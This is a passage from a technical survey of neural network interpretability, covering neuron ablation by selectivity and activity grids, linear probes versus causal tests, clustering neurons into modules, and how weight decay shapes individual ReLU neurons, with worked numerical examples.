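2. They rotate the axes. One new axis measures selectivity, the difference a − b, and the other measures overall activity, which is proportional to a + b.
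3. They cut the plane into four strips along the selectivity axis, with the same number of neurons in each.
4. They cut each strip into four cells along the activity axis, again with equal numbers. This gives a 4-by-4 grid in which each cell holds a sixteenth of the layer.
5. They set all the neurons in one cell to zero, run the images through the network, and repeat this for each of the other cells.

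Suppose the target class is "cat" and a layer has 16 neurons, so each cell contains one neuron. The table gives each neuron's average activation on cats, followed by its average on other classes.

| | Least active | Second | Third | Most active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest preference for cats | 3, 0 | 5, 1 | 6, 2 | 9, 1 |
| Slight preference for cats | 1, 0 | 3, 1 | 5, 4 | 8, 6 |
| Little preference | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
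| Preference for other classes | 0, 2 | 0, 4 | 2, 5 | 4, 8 |

The neuron in the top right corner has a selectivity of 9 − 1 = 8 and an average activity of 5. That is the highest activity in its strip but would be only the second highest in the strip below, because each strip has its own activity boundaries.

The score for a cell is the average number of ranks that the target class falls, counting only images of that class. If zeroing the corner neuron moves "cat" from 1st to 41st place on one cat image and from 2nd to 22nd on another, the score is 30, the average of 40 and 20.

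### The most damaging cells

Hayne and colleagues applied the grid to four convolutional networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. For AlexNet, they used 2,500 images from 50 classes. The 50 classes, seven layers and 16 cells per layer give 5,600 combinations. They used only eight classes for the other networks.

| Network | Target classes | Pattern of damage, averaged over layers |
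|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 50 | The most selective and most active cell does by far the most damage |
| VGG16 | 8 | Same as AlexNet |
| ResNet101 | 8 | The same cell does the most damage, but others also matter |
| MobileNetV2 | 8 | The same cell does the most damage, and other highly active cells also matter |

The size of the effect varied greatly between classes. Removing the most selective and most active cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer made "bookcase" fall by nearly 300 ranks out of 1,000. For "junco", a small songbird, no cell in any layer caused a fall of more than 60 ranks, and the most damaging cell was in the second fully connected layer. The score measures changes in rank, so these figures can't be read as drops in accuracy.

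The damage generally fell sharply from the corner cell to its neighbours. Hayne and colleagues suggest that selectivity alone predicted damage so poorly in earlier studies because it groups the neurons in the corner cell with equally selective but less active neurons whose removal does little damage.

The class selectivity index from the previous section can make this problem worse because it is a ratio. In the example, the neurons with averages of (3, 0) and (1, 0) both have an index of 1 for cats, while the corner neuron has 0.8. Removing the neurons with the highest index first would therefore start with these two weakly active neurons. This may help explain why Ranadive and colleagues found that removing the most selective channels first often did less damage than removing channels at random.

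### Linear probes and what they can decode

Hayne and colleagues also measured how much information about the target class each cell contained, using linear probes. Alain and Bengio introduced this method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations while leaving the network itself unchanged. It computes

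ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the list of activations, W and b are the probe's own weights and biases, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe predicts the class well, the class is decodable from those activations.

The probes did best on cells that strongly preferred the target class and on cells that strongly preferred other classes. Yet removing most of these cells hardly affected the network's ability to recognise the target class. Probing and ablation agreed only in part, mainly on the most selective and most active cell. Hayne and colleagues think this overlap explains why probes are still somewhat useful for interpreting networks.

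Neurons that prefer other classes show how such a mismatch can arise. The neuron with averages of 0, 4 is inactive on cat images, so a probe can treat zero activation as evidence for a cat. Zeroing the neuron changes nothing on those images, because its activation is already zero. Any damage would appear on images of other classes, which the score leaves out. Mean ablation would instead set the neuron to about 4 on cat images, a value typical of other classes. So part of the contrast between probing and ablation may come from using zero ablation and a score based on one class.

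A more general reason for the mismatch is that the probe and the network learn separately, so the probe may use information that the network ignores, as Belinkov explains in *Probing Classifiers* (2021). Belinkov describes a test in which every training example had the same value of a linguistic property, so the property was useless for the model's task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's activations. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also warns that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never use.

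In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probes with activation patching in a vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles, and found mismatches in both directions. Activation patching replaces chosen activations with those from another image, in this case one with a different number of objects. A vision transformer keeps a set of activations for each image patch and another set, the CLS token, from which it reads its answer.

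| Activations | Can a probe decode the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Object patches, middle layers | Only weakly | Yes |
| Object patches, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, middle layers | Yes, about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token, final layers | Yes | Yes |

In the final layers, the object patches contain the count but no longer pass it to the CLS token. Huang and Chang saw the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images, though they tested only one trained network on a very simple task.

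A language-model experiment also supports taking activity into account. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct is processing a true or a false statement. They split the model's activations into features, which are patterns of activation spread over many neurons. They ranked the features twice, by how strongly the probe weights them and by how sensitive the model's answer is to them. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

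Removing 16 features that ranked high on both the probe and sensitivity rankings changed 13% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%. Choosing 16 features by activation as well as probe weight, without using the sensitivity ranking, raised the figure from 6.1% to 17.6%. Ranking the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half narrowed the gap between shared and probe-only features to 12.2% against 8.5%.

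### Information in cells that do no damage

A small drop after ablation doesn't show that the network doesn't use the information in a cell, because other cells may duplicate it, as neurons P and Q did in the earlier example. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested whether ablation removes information from sequence models. In one transformer trained to track how deeply brackets are nested, removing the direction that the probe used reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third. A new probe trained on the remaining activations was still 100% accurate, so the ablation had not removed the information. Jiang then removed directions one after another until no linear probe did better than chance. In two pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by less than 3%.

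The grid experiment removes one cell at a time, so it can show how much AlexNet depends on each cell, but not whether AlexNet uses the kind of information the cell contains. A stronger test would remove all the cells from which a probe can decode the class, train a new probe on the rest of the layer, and compare the damage with the damage from removing random groups of the same size.

### Limitations of the grid experiment

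The cells in a layer contain equal numbers of neurons, so comparisons within the layer are fair in that respect, but zeroing removes more activation from some cells than from others. A neuron's average response to the target class is its average activity plus half its selectivity, so the most selective and most active cell tends to contain the neurons that respond most strongly to the target. Zeroing them causes an especially large disturbance on images of the target class, which are the ones that matter for the comparison.

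Mean ablation could help separate the size of a neuron's response from the information it carries. Of the two example neurons, one averages 9 on cats and 1 on other images, and the other averages 8 and 6. Zeroing them lowers their average activations on cats by 9 and 8, while mean ablation lowers them by about 8 and 2 if cats are rare. Hayne and colleagues used only zero ablation, so their results don't show whether the corner cell would stand out as clearly under mean ablation.

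The experiment has several other limitations:

- **Grid size:** Hayne and colleagues chose the 4-by-4 grid by hand. A finer grid might split the corner cell into a few vital neurons and many dispensable ones.
- **Number of neurons:** Cells contain more neurons in larger layers, so scores are not comparable between layers. The paper also doesn't define a convolutional "unit". A cell in AlexNet's third convolutional layer would contain 24 neurons if each channel counts as one, but 4,056 if each position does.
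- **Number of classes:** Results for three of the networks rest on eight of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Since bookcase and junco differed so much, eight classes may not be representative.
- **Training:** The networks differ in depth, layout and training. Hayne and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation may spread class information over more neurons, but the experiment cannot isolate its effect or that of weight decay.

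### Later experiments with similar groups

The later studies described here also group neurons by response, but they do not repeat the grid. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained an AlexNet to tell ImageNet pictures apart without using labels, then trained a readout to name the 1,000 classes. They used a separate set of pictures to identify neurons that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, and zeroed each group across all layers.

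Removing the face neurons lowered top-5 accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes it affected most, which included several dog breeds and "seat belt". Removing the scene neurons raised accuracy on the same classes by 2.4 points. Prince and colleagues chose the ten classes using one set of images and measured the change in accuracy on another, so chance in picking the worst classes doesn't explain the difference.

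They also found that the more strongly a class activated a group before ablation, the more accuracy on that class fell afterwards. The average correlation between activation and change in accuracy was −0.57, compared with close to zero for random control groups of the same size in each layer. This supports Hayne and colleagues' emphasis on activity, but here too zero ablation causes the largest disturbance for the classes that activate the group most.

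*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also reports selective damage, in a model that processes several kinds of input. Suppressing the 10% of neurons in the model's image-processing part that were most selective for faces impaired face recognition. Face recognition did not depend in the same way on neurons selective for other categories.

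*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) first uses a gradient-based score to select neurons that strongly influence a chosen class, then groups those that respond to similar image patches. In ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, removing the selected neurons reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of random ones. At one GoogLeNet layer, accuracy on the tested classes fell almost to zero, while random removal had little effect.

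NeurFlow also used the groups to study images that ResNet50 wrongly labelled "bee". Removing groups that responded to pink petals or green backgrounds changed these predictions, whereas removing random neurons made almost no difference. Because NeurFlow selects neurons partly by their influence on the class, its results don't show how well selecting them by response alone would identify groups whose removal changes predictions.

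## Groups formed by connections or by similar function

The activity grid sorts neurons by how they respond to one chosen class. Other methods compare neurons with one another and group those that are strongly connected, tend to be active together, or affect the network's output in similar ways. If such a group does one part of the task, ablating it should remove that part completely, while ablating a random group of the same size would remove a few neurons from many parts.

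### A network as a graph

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with edges between some of them. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, turn an image classifier into a graph in which each neuron is a node and each edge has a strength. They calculate the strengths in two ways:

- **From the network's weights:** An edge joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them. For two convolutional channels, it is the sum of the absolute values of the filter weights that link them. This method needs no images.
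- **From activations:** An edge can join any two neurons, and its strength is the square of the rank correlation between their activations on a validation set. Hod and colleagues use the sums before ReLU, because a strongly negative sum may still indicate that a feature is absent.

Both methods ignore signs, so a weight of −4 connects two neurons as strongly as a weight of 4, and two neurons with exactly opposite responses count as similar.

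### The normalised cut

Suppose neurons A and B feed neurons C, D and E with these weights:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −4 | 1 |

A good division into clusters has strong edges inside the clusters and weak ones between them. Minimising the total strength of the edges between clusters would not work well, because it favours splitting off a single weakly connected neuron. Here, separating E from the rest cuts only one edge of strength 1. The normalised cut, or n-cut, corrects for this by comparing the edges that leave each cluster with all the edges its neurons have:

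n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ)/vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ) is the total strength of the edges that leave cluster Xᵢ. The volume, vol(Xᵢ), is the sum of the edge strengths at each neuron in the cluster, so an edge inside the cluster counts twice. In the example, the volumes of A to E are 5, 6, 5, 5 and 1.

| Clusters | Strength of edges between them | n-cut |
|---|---|---|
| {A, C} and {B, D, E} | 2 | 2/10 + 2/12 = 0.37 |
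| {E} and {A, B, C, D} | 1 | 1/1 + 1/21 = 1.05 |
| {A, D} and {B, C, E} | 8 | 8/10 + 8/12 = 1.47 |

The first division has the lowest n-cut of all the ways to split this graph in two. Hod and colleagues halve the sum, but this does not change the best division.

Filan, Hod and colleagues (2020) relate the n-cut to a probability in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*. If you pick one of the k clusters at random, then pick an edge at its neurons with probability proportional to the edge's strength, the probability that the edge leaves the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. For the best division in the example, this is 0.37/2, or about 18%.

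Real classifiers divide much less cleanly. Filan and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, pruned 90% of the weights, and divided each network into four clusters. The average n-cut was 2.00, so an edge picked in this way leaves its cluster half the time. Shuffling the weights within each layer raised the n-cut only to 2.04. On Fashion-MNIST the figures were 1.88 and 1.99. The clusters are therefore slightly more separate than those in shuffled networks, but they are still heavily connected, so ablating one also disturbs the others.

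### Spectral clustering

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut takes too long in a large graph, so researchers use an approximation called spectral clustering. It has four steps:

1. Put the edge strengths in a table A, with a row and a column for each neuron. Put each neuron's volume on the diagonal of a second table D, and compute L = D − A.
2. Find the k lists of numbers u that satisfy Lu = λDu with the smallest values of λ. Each list has one number per neuron, and λ is small when strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
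3. Use a neuron's numbers in the k lists as its coordinates, so that each neuron becomes a point.
4. Group nearby points with the k-means algorithm. It starts with k trial centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups settle.

In the five-neuron example with k = 2, every neuron has the same number in the first list. In the second list, A has 1.00 and C has 0.99, while B, D and E have −0.83, −0.73 and −1.30. The algorithm therefore finds the best division, {A, C} and {B, D, E}.

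### Comparing clusters with random control groups

Hod and colleagues tested whether clusters found in this way matter more to accuracy than random sets of neurons. They divided the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks into 32. Because different layers learn different kinds of features, they split each cluster by layer and ablated each part as a separate group, leaving out groups that contained only one neuron or a whole layer. To ablate a group, they set the weights into and out of its neurons to zero, which has the same effect as zero ablation. They did the same to 19 random control groups, each with the same number of neurons from the same layer.

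They summarise the results with two measures. The Fisher statistic uses only ranks. Each group gets a percentile p among the 20 accuracy drops (its own and those of its 19 controls), where a low p means an unusually large drop. For n groups, the statistic is

F = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

With 20 drops, p can be 0.025, 0.075 and so on up to 0.975. A group that does more damage than all its controls adds 3.69 to the sum, one near the middle adds about 0.7, and one that does less damage than all its controls adds 0.03. If the clusters were no different from random groups, the average would be 0.98.

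The effect measure uses the size of the drops. If x is the drop for a group and m is the mean drop for its controls, the measure is the average over all groups of

2x/(x + m)

The score ranges from 0 to 2 and is 1 when x equals m. A group that does three times as much damage as its controls scores 1.5, and one that does a third as much scores 0.5. Hod and colleagues chose this formula over the simpler x/m to avoid dividing by zero, and they count a negative x as zero.

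The two measures can give conflicting results. Suppose 3 groups out of 10 do twice as much damage as their controls and rank above all of them, while the other 7 do a third as much and rank below all of them. The Fisher statistic is 1.12, which is above chance, because it gives most weight to the groups that rank highest against their controls. The effect measure is only 0.75, because the typical group does less damage than its controls.

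Ablating the clusters can do more damage in total than ablating their controls even when the effect measure is below 1, because the formula limits how much one vital group can raise the average. For example, if ablating one group does 10 times as much damage as ablating its controls and ablating each of three others does half as much, the effect measure is 0.95, but the average of x/m is 2.9.

### Often important, but not always on average

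The table gives the Fisher statistic for the accuracy drop, followed by the effect measure. "Whole network" means one graph covered all the layers, and "by layer" means each layer had its own graph, which also included the adjacent layers. For the first three rows, the Fisher statistics are averages over five trained networks.

| Network | Weights, whole network | Weights, by layer | Activations, whole network | Activations, by layer |
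|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13; 1.12 | 2.05; 1.06 | 1.46; 0.88 | 1.69; 0.93 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29; 0.84 | 1.10; 0.81 | 1.73; 1.08 | 1.46; 0.94 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50; 0.68 | 1.15; 0.81 | 1.40; 0.93 | 1.56; 0.96 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54; 1.21 | 2.15; 1.17 | 1.89; 1.13 | 1.66; 1.06 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42; 0.93 | 1.29; 0.97 | 1.30; 0.98 | 1.31; 0.98 |

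The Fisher statistic was significantly above chance in 19 of the 20 cases, all except the small convolutional network with weight-based clustering by layer. The effect measure was more than two standard errors above 1 in only five cases, four of them in VGG-16, and more than two standard errors below 1 in six. Clustering therefore finds more highly important groups than random selection does, but in most of these networks the typical cluster is no more important than a random group. Filan's later dissertation, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), includes this work and draws the same conclusion.

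No clustering method was clearly best. This is surprising, because clustering by weights uses no information about how the neurons respond to images.

Hod and colleagues considered whether redundancy could explain the results. If a cluster contains every copy of a feature, ablating it removes the feature entirely, whereas ablating a random group would leave some copies in place. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because clustering by activations should find copies more easily than clustering by weights, yet it did not find important groups more reliably. Clustering could also produce unusually unimportant groups, for example by putting weakly connected or inactive neurons together. If one network contained both kinds of group, that would explain why the two measures disagree.

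Hod and colleagues also tested whether the groups specialise. For each group, they subtracted the smallest accuracy drop for any class from the largest. Unusually wide ranges were significantly more common than chance would predict only in the CIFAR-10 network with weight-based clustering, and even there the typical group had a narrower range than the controls. There was stronger evidence that neurons in the same group respond to similar image features. The researchers computed an image to activate each group as strongly as possible, and in the CIFAR-10 network the typical activation-based group reached roughly twice the activation of a random one. In a simpler test, they trained networks to output the last digit of the sum of two digits shown side by side. Almost every group in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the image.

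The networks differed in their regularisers as well as in layout and dataset:

- **MNIST networks:** Hod and colleagues list no regulariser for either type.
- **VGG on CIFAR-10:** They used dropout and an L2 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0005. The optimiser was Adam, so this is not the same as true weight decay.
- **ImageNet networks:** They downloaded these already trained and do not report the regularisers.

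The differences between rows therefore can't show what weight decay does to the importance of clusters.

### What the random controls leave out

The random control groups match each cluster in layer and number of neurons, but not in the size of the neurons' weights or activations. Ablating a cluster with large outgoing weights might do more damage than ablating its controls only because it causes a larger disturbance. Kousar and Zia addressed a similar problem in MambaVision by applying shuffled disturbances of equal size. A researcher could choose control neurons with similar average activations and outgoing weights, but Hod and colleagues did not.

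The number of controls also matters. With 19 controls, a random group has a 5% chance of doing more damage than all of them. Filan and colleagues had earlier used 100 controls per group, in a Fashion-MNIST network trained with dropout and pruning and divided into 10 clusters. They called a group important only if it did more damage than all 100 controls, lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point, and contained at least 5% of its layer. Many groups were too small, and many others did more damage than all their controls but lowered accuracy by less than 1 point. Several met all three conditions.

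They then ablated pairs of important groups in different layers. If group X no longer mattered once Y was missing, or the reverse, they inferred that information flows from the earlier group to the later one. But this pattern can have other causes. In the exclusive-or example, ablating Q does no further harm once P is missing, although neither neuron sends anything to the other.

### What drives two neurons and what they affect

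Two neurons with correlated activations respond to similar images, but later layers may use them for different purposes. *Clustering units in neural networks* (Lange, Rolnick and Kording, 2022) compares "upstream" measures of similarity, which are based on what drives two neurons, with "downstream" measures, which are based on what the neurons affect. For each measure, the similarity of neurons i and j is the absolute value of the formula in the last column.

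| Measure | Family | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance | Upstream | Σₖ (hᵢ − h̄ᵢ)(hⱼ − h̄ⱼ) / (K − 1) |
| Input sensitivity | Upstream | Σₖ Σₚ (∂hᵢ/∂xₚ)(∂hⱼ/∂xₚ) / K |
| Output sensitivity | Downstream | Σₖ Σ_c (∂y_c/∂hᵢ)(∂y_c/∂hⱼ) / K |
| Loss Hessian | Downstream | Σₖ ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ / K |

Here k indexes the K images, p the pixels and c the classes. Neuron i has activation hᵢ and mean activation h̄ᵢ. The score for class c is y_c, and the loss is L. Input sensitivity is high if changing the same pixels changes both neurons' activations. Output sensitivity is high if changing either neuron's activation changes the same class scores.

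Suppose two neurons both respond to fur, but one raises only the cat score and the other only the dog score. They are similar upstream, but their downstream similarity is zero because they affect different scores. A fur neuron and an ear neuron that both raise the cat score are similar downstream, even if they respond to different pixels.

The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures how much the effect of changing one neuron's activation depends on another's, so it is closely related to the interaction J. If damage means a rise in loss, the interaction between two zero-ablated neurons on one image is approximately hᵢhⱼ × ∂²L/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ. This approximation holds only when the activations are small enough for the second derivative to stay nearly constant.

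To form groups, Lange and colleagues look for the division of a layer with the highest modularity score:

Q = Σ_c (e_c − a_c²)

Here c indexes the clusters. The term e_c is the share of the layer's total similarity that lies between neurons inside cluster c, and a_c is the share that involves the cluster's neurons, with similarity to outside neurons counted half. The square, a_c², is the share expected inside the cluster by chance.

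The score works for any graph. In the five-neuron graph above, cluster {A, C} has e = 8/22 and a = 10/22, and cluster {B, D, E} has e = 10/22 and a = 12/22, so Q is 0.31. Putting all the neurons in one cluster gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Unlike the spectral method, maximising Q does not require choosing the number of clusters in advance. Lange and colleagues start from a spectral division, then repeatedly pick a neuron at random and reconsider which cluster it belongs to.

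They trained 270 fully connected networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and discarded 21 with test accuracy below 80%. They varied the strength of three regularisers. Dropout raised Q the most, while the L2 and L1 penalties had smaller effects. For each layer, they formed clusters with all four measures and with a normalised version of each.

The upstream measures largely agreed with one another, as did the downstream measures, but the two families grouped neurons differently. The researchers had expected all the measures to give similar clusters. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, while the agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training. Training also slightly reduced the difference between the two families.

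Neurons clustered by similar responses may therefore not have similar effects. Lange and colleagues did not ablate any of their groups, so they provide no evidence about which family of measures better identifies groups whose removal lowers accuracy. Downstream measures seem closer to what ablation tests, but they describe the effects of small changes, and ablation can change an activation greatly.

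Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) combined grouping by effect with ablation in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They scored the neurons of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on ten million pieces of text with the Taylor criterion, using the log-probability of the predicted next word in place of the loss. They then connected neurons that ranked among the top five in their layers on the same texts more often than expected by chance, and divided the resulting graph into groups.

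One group of six neurons, spread over six layers, helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Zeroing the group changed the model's predictions considerably, with a median KL divergence of 4.99, while zeroing six random neurons had almost no effect. Shilov and colleagues also zeroed nearly all of the 86,016 neurons of the same type in those layers, keeping only the six and four others that matter for a large share of all texts. The median divergence was then only 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, which suggests some redundancy.

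Random neurons are a weak baseline here, because the method selects neurons that already have high estimated importance. The groups also explain only part of what the model does. Some group was both necessary and sufficient for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new texts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%.

### Neuron clusters in a vision transformer

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, studied the neurons in the fully connected layers of a vision transformer trained to classify CIFAR-100. They divided each layer into 96 equal-sized clusters using a form of k-means on the neurons' incoming weights. Neurons with similar incoming weights should often be active together.

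They also selected neurons for each of the dataset's 20 superclasses, such as fish or insects, by comparing average absolute activations on the superclass with those on the whole dataset. They then removed enough of these neurons to lower accuracy on the superclass by a target amount. At a target of 50%, related superclasses often lost accuracy together, as insects did with other invertebrates, and fish with reptiles and aquatic mammals. Removing the neurons for one superclass could harm a second more than removing the second's neurons harmed the first. At a target of 80%, the damage was much less specific.

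The selected neurons were concentrated in relatively few clusters, especially in the early layers, and more so than in an untrained network. Clusters based on weights alone therefore partly match groups based on responses. But the ablations removed the selected neurons rather than whole clusters, so they do not show how important the clusters are.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman also selected neurons for each superclass in an untrained network with random weights and measured how many neurons each pair of superclasses shared. The pattern was unexpectedly similar to that in the trained network, although training increased the overlap for some similar superclasses, such as the two vehicle categories, and reduced the most extreme overlaps. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that some useful structure may exist before training. A simpler explanation is that similar pictures produce similar activations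 even when the weights are random. For example, photographs of fish and dolphins both contain a lot of blue. Overlap between classes is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned specialised groups, unless it clearly exceeds the overlap in an untrained network. The comparison used only one set of random weights.

*Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers* (2025) links influential neurons across layers in transformers trained on ImageNet and likewise finds that the resulting paths cluster by image class.

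### Training clusters apart

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measure how separate clusters of neurons are by the share of a layer's squared weights that connects neurons in the same cluster. When they used a spectral method to divide an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two clusters, the share was only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. To separate the clusters more, they then trained networks with an extra term in the loss that rewards a higher share.

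Golechha and colleagues tested four clusters by zeroing one at a time and by zeroing all except one. In the network trained for separation, one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. However, clusters in an ordinary network also specialised in particular classes, so they conclude that separation did not increase specialisation. Separation did shrink the circuits for individual classes, which contained 61% more weights on average in an ordinary network.

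Rossigneux (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, reports that forcing clusters apart lowers accuracy, although Golechha and colleagues did not find this in their image classifiers. Rossigneux instead makes groups of neurons compete during training, so that the network uses only a few groups for each image, and different groups for different images. Accuracy stayed close to normal, and some groups came to respond to categories such as dogs or vehicles.

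### Functions that share neurons

All these methods assign whole neurons to groups, but a network may keep two functions separate in the same neurons. Suppose a picture's content contributes a signal a and its artistic style a signal b, and two neurons compute a + b and a − b. Ablating either neuron damages both signals, and ablating both removes both, so no grouping of the neurons could isolate the content from the style. However, the sum of the two activations is 2a and their difference is 2b, so removing the sum while keeping the difference would remove the content and leave the style intact.

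In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) found such a case in recurrent networks (which process inputs step by step) trained on simple cognitive tasks. They scored how far ablation could damage performance on each of two tasks while sparing the other. In networks with the tanh activation function, ablating groups of neurons scored 0.00, while ablating weighted combinations of neurons scored up to 0.47. With softplus, a smooth function that resembles ReLU, ablating groups of neurons scored 0.59. Grouping whole neurons may therefore work better in ReLU networks than in tanh networks, although the networks tested did not classify images.

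In vision models, Saha and colleagues found one combination of neurons for content and another for style, with some neurons in both. They tested these combinations by using them to search for images with the same content or style, but did not measure how ablation changed classification accuracy.

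## What weight decay does to individual neurons

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step, but it can eliminate one neuron and leave another almost unchanged. This happens because the gradient restores weights that lower the loss, but acts on some neurons much more often than on others.

### Neurons that are rarely active

The first section's learning rate of 0.1 and penalty coefficient of 0.0005 give a decay rate of 0.00005 per step. At that rate, a weight that receives no gradient from the task shrinks to about 37% of its original size after 20,000 steps, or about 51 passes through CIFAR-10 with mini-batches of 128 images. A neuron's contribution shrinks faster than its weights because it depends on the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. If both shrink to 37% of their original size, the contribution shrinks to 14%.

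An image on which a ReLU neuron outputs zero adds nothing to the gradient of that neuron's weights. The decay acts at every step regardless. Once training has settled, the two must cancel for every weight, a condition that Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, write as

λ′w = −∇f(w)

With λ′ = 0.0005, a weight of 1 needs an average gradient of 0.0005 to offset the decay. If the neuron is active on half of the images, each of those images has to contribute 0.001 on average, and if it is active on only 1%, each has to contribute 0.05. Rarely active neurons are therefore the most vulnerable to decay, and survive only if they make a large difference on the few images that activate them.

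A neuron that is inactive on every image gets no gradient, and decay usually cannot revive it. Take the neuron from the first section, with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.1, and suppose every image resembles the one with brightnesses 0.2 and 0.9. The sum is −0.4. If decay halves the weights and the bias, the sum becomes −0.2, which is still negative. *Spec2Weights* (2026) proves this for decay that shrinks weights and biases at the same rate, except that very strong decay combined with momentum can push the weights and bias past zero and flip their signs, reviving the neuron. At the usual momentum of 0.9, that takes a decay rate above 0.0026 per step, about 50 times the rate used here.

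Some training set-ups exempt biases from decay, and an inactive neuron can then become active again. If the weights in the example shrink to a tenth of their size while the bias stays the same, the sum is 0.04 − 0.09 + 0.1 = 0.05, which makes the neuron active. A neuron in a deeper layer can also become active again if earlier layers change its inputs.

How fast weight decay shrinks a weight that has no task gradient depends heavily on the optimiser. AdamW and plain gradient descent shrink it by a constant fraction at each step. Adam with an L2 penalty moves it towards zero by about one learning rate per step, however small the penalty, because the penalty is the weight's only gradient and Adam divides each gradient by its typical size. At a learning rate of 0.001, this brings a weight of 1 almost to zero in 1,000 steps.

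### What a ReLU neuron costs

Neurons with plenty of gradient also feel the penalty, in a way that depends on how their incoming and outgoing weights compare. Consider a network with one hidden layer and no biases:

f(x) = Σₕ vₕ ReLU(wₕ·x)

Here wₕ is the list of weights into neuron h, wₕ·x is its weighted sum, and vₕ is the list of weights out of it. The norm ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. As with the rescaled two-pixel neuron earlier, multiplying w by a positive c and dividing v by c leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(cw·x) = c ReLU(w·x). The L2 penalty on the neuron does change:

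(λ′/2)(c²‖w‖² + ‖v‖²/c²)

This is smallest when c² = ‖v‖/‖w‖, which makes the two norms equal. At that point the penalty is λ′‖w‖‖v‖.

Suppose the norms are 4 and 1, so their squares sum to 17. With c = ½, both norms become 2, and the squares sum to 8. This is twice the product 4 × 1 and the smallest sum any rescaling can give.

*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) proves that, for a network with one output, minimising the loss with an L2 penalty on both layers is the same as minimising it with the norm of each neuron's incoming weights capped at 1 and a penalty on the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization* (Parhi and Nowak, 2023) extends the balance condition to deep networks. If the biases are not penalised, every ReLU neuron has incoming and outgoing weights of equal norm at the minimum of the penalised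 loss. Parhi and Nowak trace an early version of the result to 1998 and note that it became well known only after it was rediscovered in 2015.

### Few distinct neurons, but any number of copies

Squared penalties normally favor several small weights over one large one. In a linear model with two identical inputs, replacing one weight of 2 with two weights of 1 cuts the sum of squares from 4 to 2. For ReLU neurons, the sum of products tends instead to favor concentrating the computation in fewer neurons.

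A neuron's strength is the product s = ‖w‖‖v‖. Every unit of strength, including the first, adds λ′ to the penalised loss. If λ′ is 0.0005 and a neuron lowers the unpenalised loss by only 0.0003 per unit of strength, the penalised loss is lowest with the neuron removed. If the penalty were (λ′/2)s² instead, the first small amount of strength would add almost nothing to it, and the penalised loss would be lowest with the same neuron at s = 0.6. Statisticians have long used penalties on absolute values to set many coefficients to exactly zero, which works for the same reason.

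Merging neurons that are active on the same images can also reduce the penalty. Suppose two neurons each pass the brightness of a different pixel to the same output, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. The product of the incoming and outgoing weight norms is 1 for each neuron, for a total of 2. Since brightness is never negative, a single neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1 gives the same output for all images, and its product is √2, or about 1.41.

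Merging exact copies saves nothing, however. The table shows several ways of computing what one neuron with both norms equal to 2 computes.

| Arrangement | Norms of each neuron | Sum of products |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Two equal copies | 1.41 and 1.41 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| Four equal copies | 1 and 1 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| Two copies that share the work 3 to 1 | 1.73 and 1.73; 1 and 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 |

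An L2 penalty favours few distinct neurons but does not depend on how many copies of each there are. A layer could therefore minimise the penalty and still contain many redundant neurons.

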